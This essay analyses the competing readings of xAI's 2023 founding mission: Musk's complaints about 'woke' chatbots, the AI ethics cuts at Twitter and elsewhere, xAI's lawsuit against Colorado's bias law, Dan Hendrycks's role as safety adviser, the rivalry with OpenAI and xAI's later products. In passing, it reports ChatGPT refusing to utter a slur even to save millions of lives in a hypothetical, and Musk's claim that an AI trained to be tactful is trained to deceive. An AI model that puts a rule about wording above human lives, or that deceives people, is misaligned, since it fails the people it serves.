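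By equating tact with deceit, Musk tied a culture-war complaint about manners to AI safety almost seven months before xAI announced its mission. By that reasoning, a developer who teaches a chatbot to avoid offence is teaching it to deceive, and in Musk's theory a deceptive AI is the kind that ends up killing people.

Another of Musk's complaints fits the equation less well. In February 2023 he called it "concerning" that ChatGPT would not utter a racial slur even to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb in a hypothetical case. No fact was in dispute. ChatGPT's apparent mistake was to put a rule about language ahead of millions of lives. That is a reasonable worry about a machine that may one day make decisions, but fixing it requires better moral judgement, which Musk's plan was supposed to do without.

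At the end of that month The Information, a technology news site, reported that Musk had been approaching researchers about a new laboratory to rival OpenAI. The reporters, Jon Victor and Jessica Lessin, relied on two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had been briefed on the conversations. Their headline began "Fighting 'Woke AI'". They wrote that Musk's comments "imply" a chatbot with fewer restrictions on divisive subjects, but this was their inference. Igor Babuschkin, the one recruit they interviewed and later a co-founder of xAI, said Musk's objective was not to build a chatbot with fewer content safeguards. He said the aim was "to improve the reasoning abilities and the factualness" of language models.

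Babuschkin's denial deserves some weight because, unlike the press, he was talking to Musk about the project. He also had a reason to make it sound respectable, since he would soon need to recruit other researchers. Musk's public comments did little to support the denial. When a Twitter user shared The Information's story and called ChatGPT biased and "very problematic", Musk answered "Absolutely", and around the same time he began posting about "Based AI". Babuschkin and Musk may have wanted different things from the same model, and a company can work on both better reasoning and ruder answers.

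By July the political complaint had become company policy. At the event on 14 July, Musk told Alex Lorusso, a right-wing commentator who posts as @alx, that there was significant danger in training an AI to be politically correct, or in training it not to say what it thinks is true. He said that xAI would let its AI say what it believed, and that he expected criticism for it. The launch page, published two days earlier, had not mentioned political correctness, but xAI included Musk's answer in its own written summary of the event, which the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces.

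Musk did not object to every political limit on AI. China had just published rules requiring AI tools offered to the public to "adhere to the core values of socialism", a much stricter requirement than anything OpenAI had imposed on ChatGPT. Musk talked about China at the event but did not comment on the rules, as Hawley noted, though it is unclear whether anyone asked him to.

ABC News had already put Musk's complaint to five specialists in April, after his television interview about TruthGPT, for Zahn's *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'* (2023). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, agreed that unreliable chatbots were a safety risk but thought it was a mistake to tie the question to political correctness. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said the complaint arose because people thought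 most of the text used to train ChatGPT leaned left. Her colleague Ruslan Salakhutdinov said that a product with millions of users needs safeguards, and that making them neutral depends partly on the designers' judgement. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, said he thought that by "truth" Musk meant "agrees with me."

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the less personal point that a developer must know where a sensible line lies before an AI can draw it. All five were talking about what a chatbot should be allowed to say. None said that Musk was attacking AI ethics as a field, and none mentioned ESG or hiring.

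People close to AI ethics often did not see ChatGPT's politeness as their achievement. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who criticised the technology from the left, thought its real politics lay in concentrated computing power and lost jobs. Keyes called a chatbot that refuses to use slurs while it replaces people's work "disenfranchisement with a smile" (quoted by EM360Tech from the magazine Motherboard). Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, considered the question of which chatbot was more woke moot. Musk objected to rules about offensive output, which are closer to trust and safety than to the measurement of bias that makes up much of AI ethics.

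### What Musk said about ESG

The claim about ESG rests on a single remark Musk made at the July event, that ESG incentives "push companies in questionable directions". He was contrasting xAI, as a private company, with Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet. He concluded that xAI was freer to operate, and that its AI could give true answers that people would find controversial.

Musk counted freedom from ESG as an advantage because it would let xAI publish unpopular answers. He didn't say that ESG forces companies to hire ethicists, or that xAI would save money by going without them. He also didn't explain how an ESG score would affect a chatbot. A scandal over racist output might lower a company's rating, which might lead funds with ESG rules to sell its shares and management to make the chatbot more cautious. But fear of lawsuits and bad headlines would make management cautious even without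 ESG, and private companies face both. Hawley reported the remark, but xAI left it out of its summary, which included the answer about political correctness.

Musk went further in a later conversation on X, which The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Slams Woke ESG Initiatives* reported with approval. He said that much of ESG was a kind of "communism rebranded", which people were inflicting on American companies without the actual shareholders' knowledge. His point about shareholders is a serious one, because fund managers vote with shares they hold for millions of savers, many of whom have never heard of the goals their money supports.

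That objection concerns who chooses a company's goals, and it leaves room for goals other than profit. xAI was still a public-benefit corporation in July 2023. Musk seems to have accepted that a company could serve a higher purpose, provided that he chose the purpose. The claimed advantage of private ownership also proved temporary, because SpaceX bought xAI and then filed to sell shares to the public.

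### The dismissals at Twitter

The best evidence for the claim about hiring comes from another company, Twitter, which in 2021 set up a team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability to look for unintended harms and biases in its own algorithms. The team found signs of racial bias in the program that cropped users' pictures, and Twitter stopped using it. The team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, also ran a contest that rewarded outsiders for finding bias in Twitter's software. The contest was the first of its kind, according to Gizmodo (2022).

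Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and mass layoffs began on 3 November. Kristian Lum, a member of the ethics team, wrote that Twitter had let go the entire team "minus one". Twitter also cut its human rights team at the same time, which had investigated abuse of the service against journalists and dissidents.

Musk had a financial reason to cut jobs. He said in November that Twitter was losing $4 million a day. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reports that the purchase had also left the company with interest payments of around $1.5 billion a year, or about $4.1 million a day. Internal emails suggested that about half of its 7,500 employees could lose their jobs.

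Even so, the ethics team did worse than an average team would have. If it had ten members and Twitter had dismissed half its staff at random, there would have been about a 1 per cent chance (11 in 1,024) that at most one member kept their job. Companies don't choose at random, and they often close whole teams. The low probability suggests that somebody picked this team, but we can't tell why from the probability alone.

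*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) cites a Wired report that Twitter's AI ethics team knew before the sale that Musk intended to eliminate it, and hurried to publish months of research while it could. Former employees said the team's unfinished work on political bias could have helped social networks avoid penalising particular viewpoints unfairly. Musk had often accused Twitter of doing this, but he fired people who were trying to measure it.

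Chowdhury told Wired, in a remark quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that there was "a lot of ideology and misunderstanding" about ethics teams. She said people saw their work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was actually scientific. Her remark comes closer to the claim that Musk was hostile to AI ethics as such than anything the ABC experts said. But she was describing the change of leadership at Twitter, not xAI or its mission.

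The trust-and-safety cuts are harder to interpret. In January 2023 Twitter dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Wagner's sources said the cuts reached the teams for misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, who ran trust and safety, confirmed several departures but denied that the cuts had targeted some of those areas. She said Twitter had merged teams that did not need two leaders and had added appeals staff. By then about 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees had left, so a smaller trust-and-safety department does not by itself show what Musk thinks of trust and safety.

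Musk's staff cuts at Twitter are relevant to xAI because the jobs are similar. Twitter's moderators decide which posts go too far, and the people who write ChatGPT's rules decide which answers do. Musk disliked both sets of decisions, and at Twitter he got rid of many of the people who made them. It would be in character for him not to hire their counterparts at a new company. In July 2023, however, this was a prediction that nobody could yet check, because xAI had no product and few employees.

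### An all-male founding team

Quartz, a business news site, noted that all twelve people named on xAI's website were men and that each appeared to be white or Asian. It connected this to known failures of AI, such as software that disproportionately flagged Black people as likely criminals or discriminated against female job applicants. It concluded that Musk seemed to have "made no effort" on AI's diversity problem and advised readers to bet on the staff "staying painfully homogenous".

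Mark Sullivan wrote in Fast Company Middle East's *An AI in Elon Musk's image* that language models pick up bias from the text they learn from, and that removing it takes countless hours of human work and judgement. He asked how rigorously a company would do that work under Musk, a self-described "free speech absolutist", and how seriously it would take guardrails. He thought that if xAI trained its models the way Musk moderated Twitter, they might talk like Musk. But he did not dismiss the mission itself, which he thought might mean training models on hard scientific subjects such as dark matter and black holes, and he called the staff extremely talented.

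These are fair questions, and the second turned out to be a good one. But Quartz and Sullivan were inferring what the team would probably neglect from who was on it. Neither wrote that xAI had refused to hire ethics or trust-and-safety staff.

The team's all-male make-up is weak evidence of a policy. Element AI, a Canadian company, reported in 2019 that women were 18 per cent of the authors at leading AI conferences. If Musk had picked his eleven colleagues at random from a group like that, all eleven would have been men about one time in nine. He did not pick at random, and several of them had worked together before, which makes an all-male group even more likely. Critics could reasonably say that he should have looked harder for women. But failing to do so is different from setting out to have no ethics staff, and hiring a woman to write training software would not have changed what xAI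 did about bias.

### The same cuts elsewhere

Bove, drawing largely on a Financial Times report of March 2023, lists cuts to ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon as well as at Twitter. If dismissing an ethics team shows hostility to AI ethics, then most of the industry was hostile to it in the winter of 2022 to 2023.

| Company | What it cut | What it told Bove |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its whole ethics and society team, as part of about 10,000 layoffs | It had moved this work into its product teams and still had "hundreds" of people on AI ethics |
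| Meta | Its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen, in September 2022 | Most members now worked directly with product teams |
| Google | An unspecified number of responsible-AI jobs | The report was inaccurate and investment in these teams continued |
| Amazon | The ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service | No immediate reply |
| Twitter | Its machine-learning ethics team, in November 2022 | It no longer had an active press office |

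According to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft executives told the ethics team that the company's leaders, including its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted OpenAI's technology in as many products as possible, as soon as possible. They did not appreciate calls to slow down. Microsoft could have reached this decision without anyone there thinking ethics was "woke". Technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the previous year, and a race to release chatbots had just begun.

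The large companies whose caution Musk mocked were cutting the same kind of staff, so starting a company without such staff was not clearly a rebellion against them. This considerably weakens the inference from Twitter to xAI. However, Microsoft kept an Office of Responsible AI to set principles and policies, and Microsoft, Meta and Google all said that the work still mattered to them. Those statements may have meant little, but Musk was saying in public that one of the aims of such work was deadly. An employee who wanted to do the work could draw conclusions from what each company said.

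### Regulation, and xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Musk's support for regulation is the other main piece of counter-evidence. At the July event he said, "We need some regulatory oversight," and called it "better than nothing" even though enforcement would be hard. According to xAI's summary, he thought that regulators should first gain insight and then adopt rules that all or most of the parties accepted, and that slowing down a little was fine if it was for safety. Shortly before the launch he had also accused OpenAI and Google of developing AI without considering the risks to humans, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, though he criticised the same companies that summer for being too careful about offence.

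Musk's later record also fits the division between AI ethics and AI safety. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and the governor vetoed. In April 2026 xAI sued in federal court to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI.

The Colorado law, SB 24-205, applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage an individual or group. The definition excluded uses of AI that increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Developers also had to publish how they managed the risk of discrimination and report cases to the attorney general, with a penalty of $20,000 for each violation.

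xAI explicitly connected its mission to this dispute in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The company wrote that it had designed Grok to follow the evidence "without regard to political correctness, ideological biases" or any other source of distortion, and that this is how Grok fulfils its basic mission of "assisting humanity in understanding the universe". It alleged that Colorado wanted to force xAI to give up that pursuit and promote the state's views, "racial justice in particular".

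In the rest of the complaint, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, xAI argued that reducing bias means changing what a model says, because a developer has to reweight the training data, add guardrails or alter the written instructions. One technique adds copies of training sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped, so that a nurse is "he" as often as "she". xAI also called the assessment of discrimination risk an "inherently subjective exercise" on which scholars disagree profoundly. This directly challenges AI ethics, whose practitioners think they can measure such risks and in some cases have done so.

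No other document in xAI's own name puts the mission and the rejection of bias rules so close together, but this one is imperfect evidence of what Musk intended in 2023. The company's lawyers wrote it almost three years later to win a free-speech case. A company that complains of compelled speech has to show that the law would make it change a view it holds, so xAI had a strong reason to describe Grok as expressing a philosophy. A company can also oppose a legal duty to test for bias and still choose to test for it.

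People could dislike Colorado's law without opposing AI ethics. The state's governor, Jared Polis, signed it with "reservations", and its attorney general, Philip Weiser, whom xAI was suing, had called it "really problematic". xAI had also sued California over a law that requires companies to disclose what data they train on, a requirement that has little to do with political correctness. In March 2026 a court refused to suspend that law while the case continued. xAI seems to dislike costly obligations in general, as most companies do.

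The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on 24 April 2026, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the law until it ruled on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new version, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* still listed the case as open in November 2026, and no judge has decided whether xAI was right.

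The subject also came up when Musk testified in his suit against OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether it was important to instil good values in AI systems, and Musk agreed. Savitt then asked whether racist or sexist training material could do harm. Musk replied that a system would not necessarily absorb those values, according to a live post from the courtroom, *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender* (2026). That is true, since later training can suppress much of what a model has picked up, but somebody has to check that it has done so, which is a large part of what AI ethics teams do.

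### Andreessen's list of enemies

In October 2023, three months after xAI's launch, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked AI ethics, ESG and trust and safety in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he posted on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life had been running for six decades under various names. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes all twelve names he listed, including "ESG", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

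Andreessen insisted that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but VentureBeat, which found his list of enemies shocking, described it as naming tech ethics "teams". The distinction matters a little to people on those teams, but someone who considers their field a campaign against life is unlikely to fund many jobs in it.

Musk would agree with parts of this list. He had attacked ESG for longer than Andreessen had, and he had cut a large number of trust-and-safety jobs. But the first of Andreessen's twelve names is "existential risk", and the seventh is the "Precautionary Principle", the idea that a new technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe. Musk gave the danger of extinction as a reason for founding xAI, and he had signed the letter asking laboratories to pause. Andreessen held that slowing the development of AI causes deaths that AI would have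 prevented, and called this "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported.

The manifesto is therefore a poor guide to what xAI's mission meant, but it is a useful comparison. It shows that in 2023 a prominent investor could denounce tech ethics by name and expect part of his audience to approve. Musk is outspoken, and he had said much ruder things about ESG. If he had founded xAI to do without ethics staff, it would be a little surprising that he didn't say so in an hour and a half of talking about the company. His silence is modest evidence against the claim about hiring.

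### The reaction in its supporters' terms

People who welcomed this turn against AI ethics saw themselves as defending free inquiry against a small group of self-appointed supervisors, not as opposing ethics. A participant in the online forum thread *Marc Andreessen* agreed with "just about everything" in the manifesto and wrote that "we are engaged in a struggle for the future." xAI opened its Colorado complaint with a more careful version of this idea, writing that whoever owns or aligns the dominant AI models "can quietly alter what counts as 'truth'", filter out inconvenient facts and shape how people see the world.

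They had some evidence. In January 2023, Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues reported that ChatGPT gave consistently pro-environmental and left-libertarian answers to 630 political statements, most of them from websites that help voters choose a party. Someone who disagreed with those answers and knew that OpenAI paid people to mark some answers down could reasonably suspect that the ratings had contributed to the slant, although the training text alone might have produced it.

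Supporters objected that bias rules require a machine to misreport the world. A White House executive order in December 2025 warned that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results". The Justice Department explained that this might happen because a company using an AI system faces a lawsuit when the system's results differ between groups, and the easiest defence is to adjust the results until the difference disappears.

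Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and Grok shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The Justice Department feared that a nervous employer would shortlist 25 of each, and so turn away five men because they are men. That would be unjust if the original choices were sound. An AI ethics researcher would want to check whether they were, perhaps by resubmitting the women's CVs under men's names. If Grok now picks 30 of them, it has been misjudging the women, and correcting those mistakes would make it more accurate. If it still picks 20, the gap has some other cause, perhaps the applicants' experience.

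The two sides disagree more about law and politics than about this test. A company devoted to what Musk called "the truth with least amount of error" ought to want to run it. Many supporters would accept the test, but they doubted that the people in charge would stop at correcting errors, and the exemption in Colorado's law for increasing diversity gave them a reason for that doubt.

Their worry about whoever owns the dominant models also applies to Musk, because he owns one. At the July event he replied that the world needs several competing AI companies, since "competition makes companies honest." By that argument, Grok can be useful without being neutral, because a reader who suspects one chatbot of a slant can ask another. Competition does less for a job applicant than for people who compare answers, because the applicant doesn't choose the employer's chatbot and may never learn that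 a chatbot read the application.

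## Other readings in 2023: a lab to prevent extinction, a rival to OpenAI, a pitch to scientists

Some commentators on xAI in July 2023 paid more attention to the safety adviser on the launch page than to Musk's politics. Others focused on Musk's quarrel with OpenAI or on how many of the founders had worked on mathematics.

### A fourth laboratory worried about extinction

VentureBeat considered xAI's choice of Dan Hendrycks as an adviser the clearest sign yet that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and now xAI were bringing the idea that AI could cause human extinction to the general public.

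The best support for this reading is Musk's own record. In 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." In 2017 he told America's state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and asked for regulation. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) collects these and other warnings. Musk had no chatbot to sell in those years, so commercial advantage doesn't easily explain these warnings. He also told the July event that he had wanted a counterweight to Google because its co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously. Page had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans, as Hawley reports. Musk was still warning about AI in September 2026, when he called the danger "very significant at this point" in a podcast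 quoted in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026).

In 2021, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. He was right about the year but did not predict his own involvement. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, his recruitment to xAI began when he emailed Igor Babuschkin to ask how the company intended to approach safety. He met Musk only late in the process. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest, and continued to run the Center for AI Safety. The terms were the same in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a page from a Singapore government conference on AI. By then he was also advising Scale AI, a company that labels training data, as *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported.

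These terms meant that Hendrycks would not get richer if xAI cut corners. They also suggest that he had little power. An outside adviser who runs another organisation can recommend that a company delay a model, but the company decides.

Hendrycks's own Center for AI Safety had been worried about xAI before he joined the company. In April 2023, its *AI Safety Newsletter 3* said that a new major developer would "likely increase competitive pressures". It explained that safety work is expensive, so even a company that cares about it may skimp when rivals are close behind. By July, the center thought xAI might worsen the race but might also direct Musk's resources towards reducing the risk, and it called the overall effect unclear. Hendrycks edited the newsletter, so this was not an independent opinion, though the July issue disclosed his role and his salary.

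Hendrycks told TIME that the April warning still stood. He had brought up competition when he first met Musk, who accepted that xAI should not race its rivals towards extinction. Hendrycks expected xAI to become a leading company with or without him, and preferred to be advising it. This is a smaller version of Musk's argument for being a participant, and it has the same weakness, since a respected safety researcher makes a new competitor look more responsible and may help it hire.

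Information Age, the news site of the Australian Computer Society, gave a hostile version of this reading. It connected xAI to longtermism through Hendrycks's center and described longtermists as people who value hypothetical future humans more than those alive today. Most longtermists would reject that description, because they usually value each life equally and point out that there could be far more lives in the future. Suppose 8 billion people are alive now and 8 trillion more will live if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point then saves, on average, 80 billion future lives and 80 million present ones. A longtermist cares mostly about the future lives, but saving the present ones would be enough to justify a good deal of safety research. Hendrycks seems to have had present people in mind. He told TIME that he would need to work for another 20 years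 at most, because after that either AI would be doing his job or everyone, including him, would be dead.

Something Musk wrote is better evidence of a link to longtermism. In August 2022 he called the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, "a close match for my philosophy". VentureBeat quotes the remark as evidence of Musk's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI. It also notes that over 90 per cent of the funding for Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety came through Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement. That money did not go to xAI, and Hendrycks denied ever having been an adherent of effective altruism.

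The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all feared AI and still started companies to build it, so the fact that Musk did the same doesn't count against grouping xAI with those labs. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers raised the apparent contradiction in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), she told his lawyers that despite the risks of AI he was creating a company "in the exact same space", and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

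### A rival to OpenAI

Musk said that xAI was competing with OpenAI and Google, so nobody disputes that it was partly a commercial venture. Sceptics suspected that the talk of the universe was for show, and that Musk mainly wanted to catch up with OpenAI, which he had helped to start and then lost.

Hagy (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI so that it could catch up with Google. Altman and the other founders refused, and Musk left in February 2018 and went back on a large planned donation. Other reporters gave more favorable reasons for his departure. Waite (2023), in *xAI*, attributed it to his fears about safety, while Information Age wrote that he left to avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla.

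The 2026 trial supported Hagy's account. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that Altman testified Musk had felt he needed "total control" of any for-profit version of OpenAI, and that the evidence showed Musk had tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla. Altman was a defendant and had every reason to describe Musk as power-hungry. Still, the attempt to bring OpenAI into Tesla makes it hard to believe that Musk left only over safety or a conflict of interest. Pastis reports that in May 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, Musk told CNBC, "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," referring to having left OpenAI too early.

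The most damaging charge was that Musk had signed the pause letter to buy time. X.AI Corp. was already 20 days old on 29 March 2023, when *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported his signature. Insider then reported that he had bought 10,000 graphics processors for an AI project at Twitter. The investor Vinod Khosla thought the call for a pause was probably a ploy to let Musk catch up, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk's call to slow AI development is likely a ploy* (2023). Khosla was not neutral, since his firm had invested in OpenAI.

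The six-month pause proposed in the letter would certainly have suited a latecomer, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while a company with no model could have worked its way up to GPT-4's level without breaking the pause. A pause beginning on 29 March would have run until late September, and Musk announced xAI in mid-July.

As a ploy, though, it had little chance of working. The letter bound nobody, and none of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Musk had also been asking for restraint for years before he had anything to gain from it. The likeliest explanation is that he sincerely wanted a pause and also stood to benefit from one. He should have told the other signatories about his company. OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court why he had not, and Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to the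 live report *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. This explains why signing was harmless, but it doesn't explain why he kept quiet. (The report wrongly has him signing before he incorporated xAI.)

Musk sued OpenAI within a year of xAI's launch, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. OpenAI argued that the suit was a way to slow it down and strengthen xAI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't establish either side's motives. The Center for AI Safety reports that when Musk was asked in testimony whether xAI had "distilled" OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own model on their outputs, he answered "partly". Distillation is an understandable way to save time, but an odd choice for a company whose founder thought those outputs were dishonest.

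Analysts disagreed about xAI's prospects. In SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk is leading a new AI startup* (2023), Charles King of the research firm Pund-IT praised the team but found it "difficult to take Musk's announcement seriously" given the billions Microsoft and Google were spending. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research was more hopeful, and thought Musk had returned to AI because it would transform the whole economy and he had to be part of it. King has been closer to the truth about consumers. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) cites a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174 per cent paid for Grok and 6 per cent for ChatGPT, though low sales don't rule out a commercial motive for founding xAI.

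### A pitch to scientists

xAI had no product at launch, so it needed staff before customers. Its launch page held little of interest to customers. It listed the team's technical contributions by name, among them Layer Normalization, the Memorizing Transformer and autoformalization. Few people outside machine learning would recognise these, but the researchers Musk hoped to hire would. They already had well-paid jobs at Google or OpenAI, and understanding "the true nature of the universe" was a more attractive reason to leave than building another chatbot.

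The founders' earlier work makes the scientific ambition more believable. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a language model could perfectly translate about a quarter of a set of mathematics competition problems from ordinary language into a formal language in which a computer can check every step. "Truth-seeking" has its clearest meaning in this field, called autoformalization, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone thinks of the answer.

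Greg Yang specialised in the theory of very large neural networks. His best-known practical result, μTransfer, addresses a problem with training wide networks. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the *n* units in the layer before it. Before training, the weights are random, so the signals largely cancel out and their sum grows only in proportion to √*n*. A training step pushes the weights in a coordinated direction, so its effect on the sum grows in proportion to *n*. A step size that suits a narrow network can therefore destabilise the training of a wide one.

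Yang and his colleagues worked out how to adjust for this. When training with a method such as Adam, the developer divides the step size for the inner layers by the factor by which the network has widened. A team can find a good step size on a network 256 units wide and divide it by 32 for a network 8,192 units wide. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the training.

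Digital Trends reports that on the day of the launch Yang called the mathematics of deep learning "profound, beautiful, and unreasonably effective". He hoped to develop a "theory of everything" for large neural networks that would take AI to the next level. At the team's event two days later, he compared the state of AI to the invention of quantum physics and general relativity (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces xAI's own summary, in which he also suggested that the company's mathematics could open new perspectives on the "Theory of Everything".

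Physicists use that phrase for a single theory of all the forces of nature, not a theory of neural networks. Yang had made progress on neural networks, but he gave no reason to expect that the same mathematics would explain gravity, one of the open questions Musk had mentioned. His work therefore gave physicists much less reason than mathematicians to take xAI's mission seriously.

Yang was still trying to attract interest in November 2023, the month Grok came out. In the abstract for *The unreasonable effectiveness of (nonlinear) random matrix theory in artificial intelligence*, a talk at the Fields Institute mathematics centre in Toronto, Yang (2023) wrote that his theory had made a critical component of Grok possible. He added that many questions remained open in an area where "mathematicians have direct control over the future of intelligence".

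Nobody at xAI said the mission was meant to attract staff, so this reading is an inference. The founding team doesn't prove it either, because its eleven members joined before xAI published the mission. Musk may have recruited them with the same idea in private, or with money, computing power and the chance to start something new.

### Which readings can be true together

Most of these readings are compatible because they are about different things. Musk may have founded xAI because he feared human extinction, resented OpenAI, or both. Dislike of "woke" chatbots relates to how he wanted the company's product to behave, and the appeal to scientists relates to who he hoped would read the mission statement.

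Some of the motives support one another. The co-founder Kyle Kosic said at the July event that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities", as McBride and Metz report. If he was right, taking customers from OpenAI would also make AI safer. The belief was convenient for someone joining a competitor, but Musk had made much the same argument about Google when he helped found OpenAI.

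Someone could also fear extinction and scorn AI ethics, because the two concerns mostly had different advocates. Several researchers quoted by VentureBeat were irritated by the attention extinction was getting. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that talking about it encourages people to believe that other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence". Kyunghyun Cho of New York University said it was "sucking the air out of the room". Timnit Gebru had already written that money from billionaires, including Musk, was shaping the field in ways that hurt marginalised groups. When Musk hired Hendrycks, he was taking advice from people these critics saw as a distraction.

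The division is visible in co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If people chose partners at random, the figure would be 50 per cent for two equally large groups, or 68 per cent if one group were four times as large as the other. Although about one collaboration in six crossed between the fields, the gap is larger than chance would produce on either assumption.

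The extinction and commercial readings conflict when safety costs money. Suppose xAI has finished a model, its testers want another month to check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI plans to release a competitor next week. If xAI was founded to prevent extinction, it should wait, but if it was founded to beat OpenAI, it will be strongly tempted to release the model before the tests are done.

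Musk's own theory also differs from the ordinary extinction-lab reading, although both start from the fear that AI could cause extinction. He expected safety to come from curiosity and honesty, while most safety researchers would also want tests and ways to correct the model. His theory is easy to confuse with the reaction against AI ethics, since either could lead xAI to loosen Grok's guardrails. The difference would show when an accurate answer embarrassed Musk or his political allies, because a company that cared about truth would leave that answer unchanged.

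None of the commentators wrote down what they expected xAI to do, so the table lists, for each reading, what we would expect if it were the main explanation.

| Reading | Research topics | Grok's training | Safety hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's own theory | Basic science, and how to make an AI curious and honest | Rewards for accuracy, whichever side the answer offends | Researchers who work on honesty and on tracing a model's errors |
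| Reaction against AI ethics | Little or no work on bias | Instructions against "woke" answers, and looser content rules | Few or no ethics and trust-and-safety staff |
| Lab to prevent extinction | Alignment, human control and tests for dangerous abilities | Strict limits on catastrophic misuse, even if rude jokes get through | A sizeable team that can delay a release |
| Rival to OpenAI | Whatever sells, such as programming tools and image generation | Fast imitation of the leading chatbots | Enough to satisfy customers and regulators |
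| Pitch to scientists | Mathematics and deep-learning theory, at least at first | Emphasis on mathematics and reasoning | No clear prediction |

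## Whether the mission decided what xAI researched and built

From 2023 to late 2026, xAI mostly released a chatbot and related products, though one might expect a company with its mission to set up a physics group, or at least to publish scientific papers regularly.

| Product | First release or announcement | What it does | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | November 2023 | Answers questions, in its own app and on X | Came close to the best public models in August 2026 |
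| Image and video generation, later called Imagine | 2024 for images, summer 2025 for video | Turns text or a still picture into images or short videos | xAI laid off most of the team in November 2026 |
| Companions | July 2025 | Animated characters that talk with users | Drew less use than xAI expected |
| Macrohard | August 2025 | AI agents meant to do any office job | xAI paused it in March 2026 |
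| Coding tools | August 2025 | Write and edit programs | Musk said in March 2026 that they did not work, and SpaceX bought Cursor that August |

The companions are the hardest of these to connect with the mission of understanding the universe. Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* pointed out that xAI put the best known, an anime character with not-safe-for-work content, in an app rated for ages 12 and up. The characters also didn't do well commercially. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they failed to hold users' attention as expected, which frustrated Musk.

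xAI was very good at building computers. In 2024 it turned an abandoned factory in Memphis into Colossus, which TIME called the world's largest supercomputer, in 122 days. It soon doubled the number of Nvidia processors there to 200,000. The same processors can train a chatbot or a model of protein folding, so the way xAI organised its staff is better evidence of its priorities.

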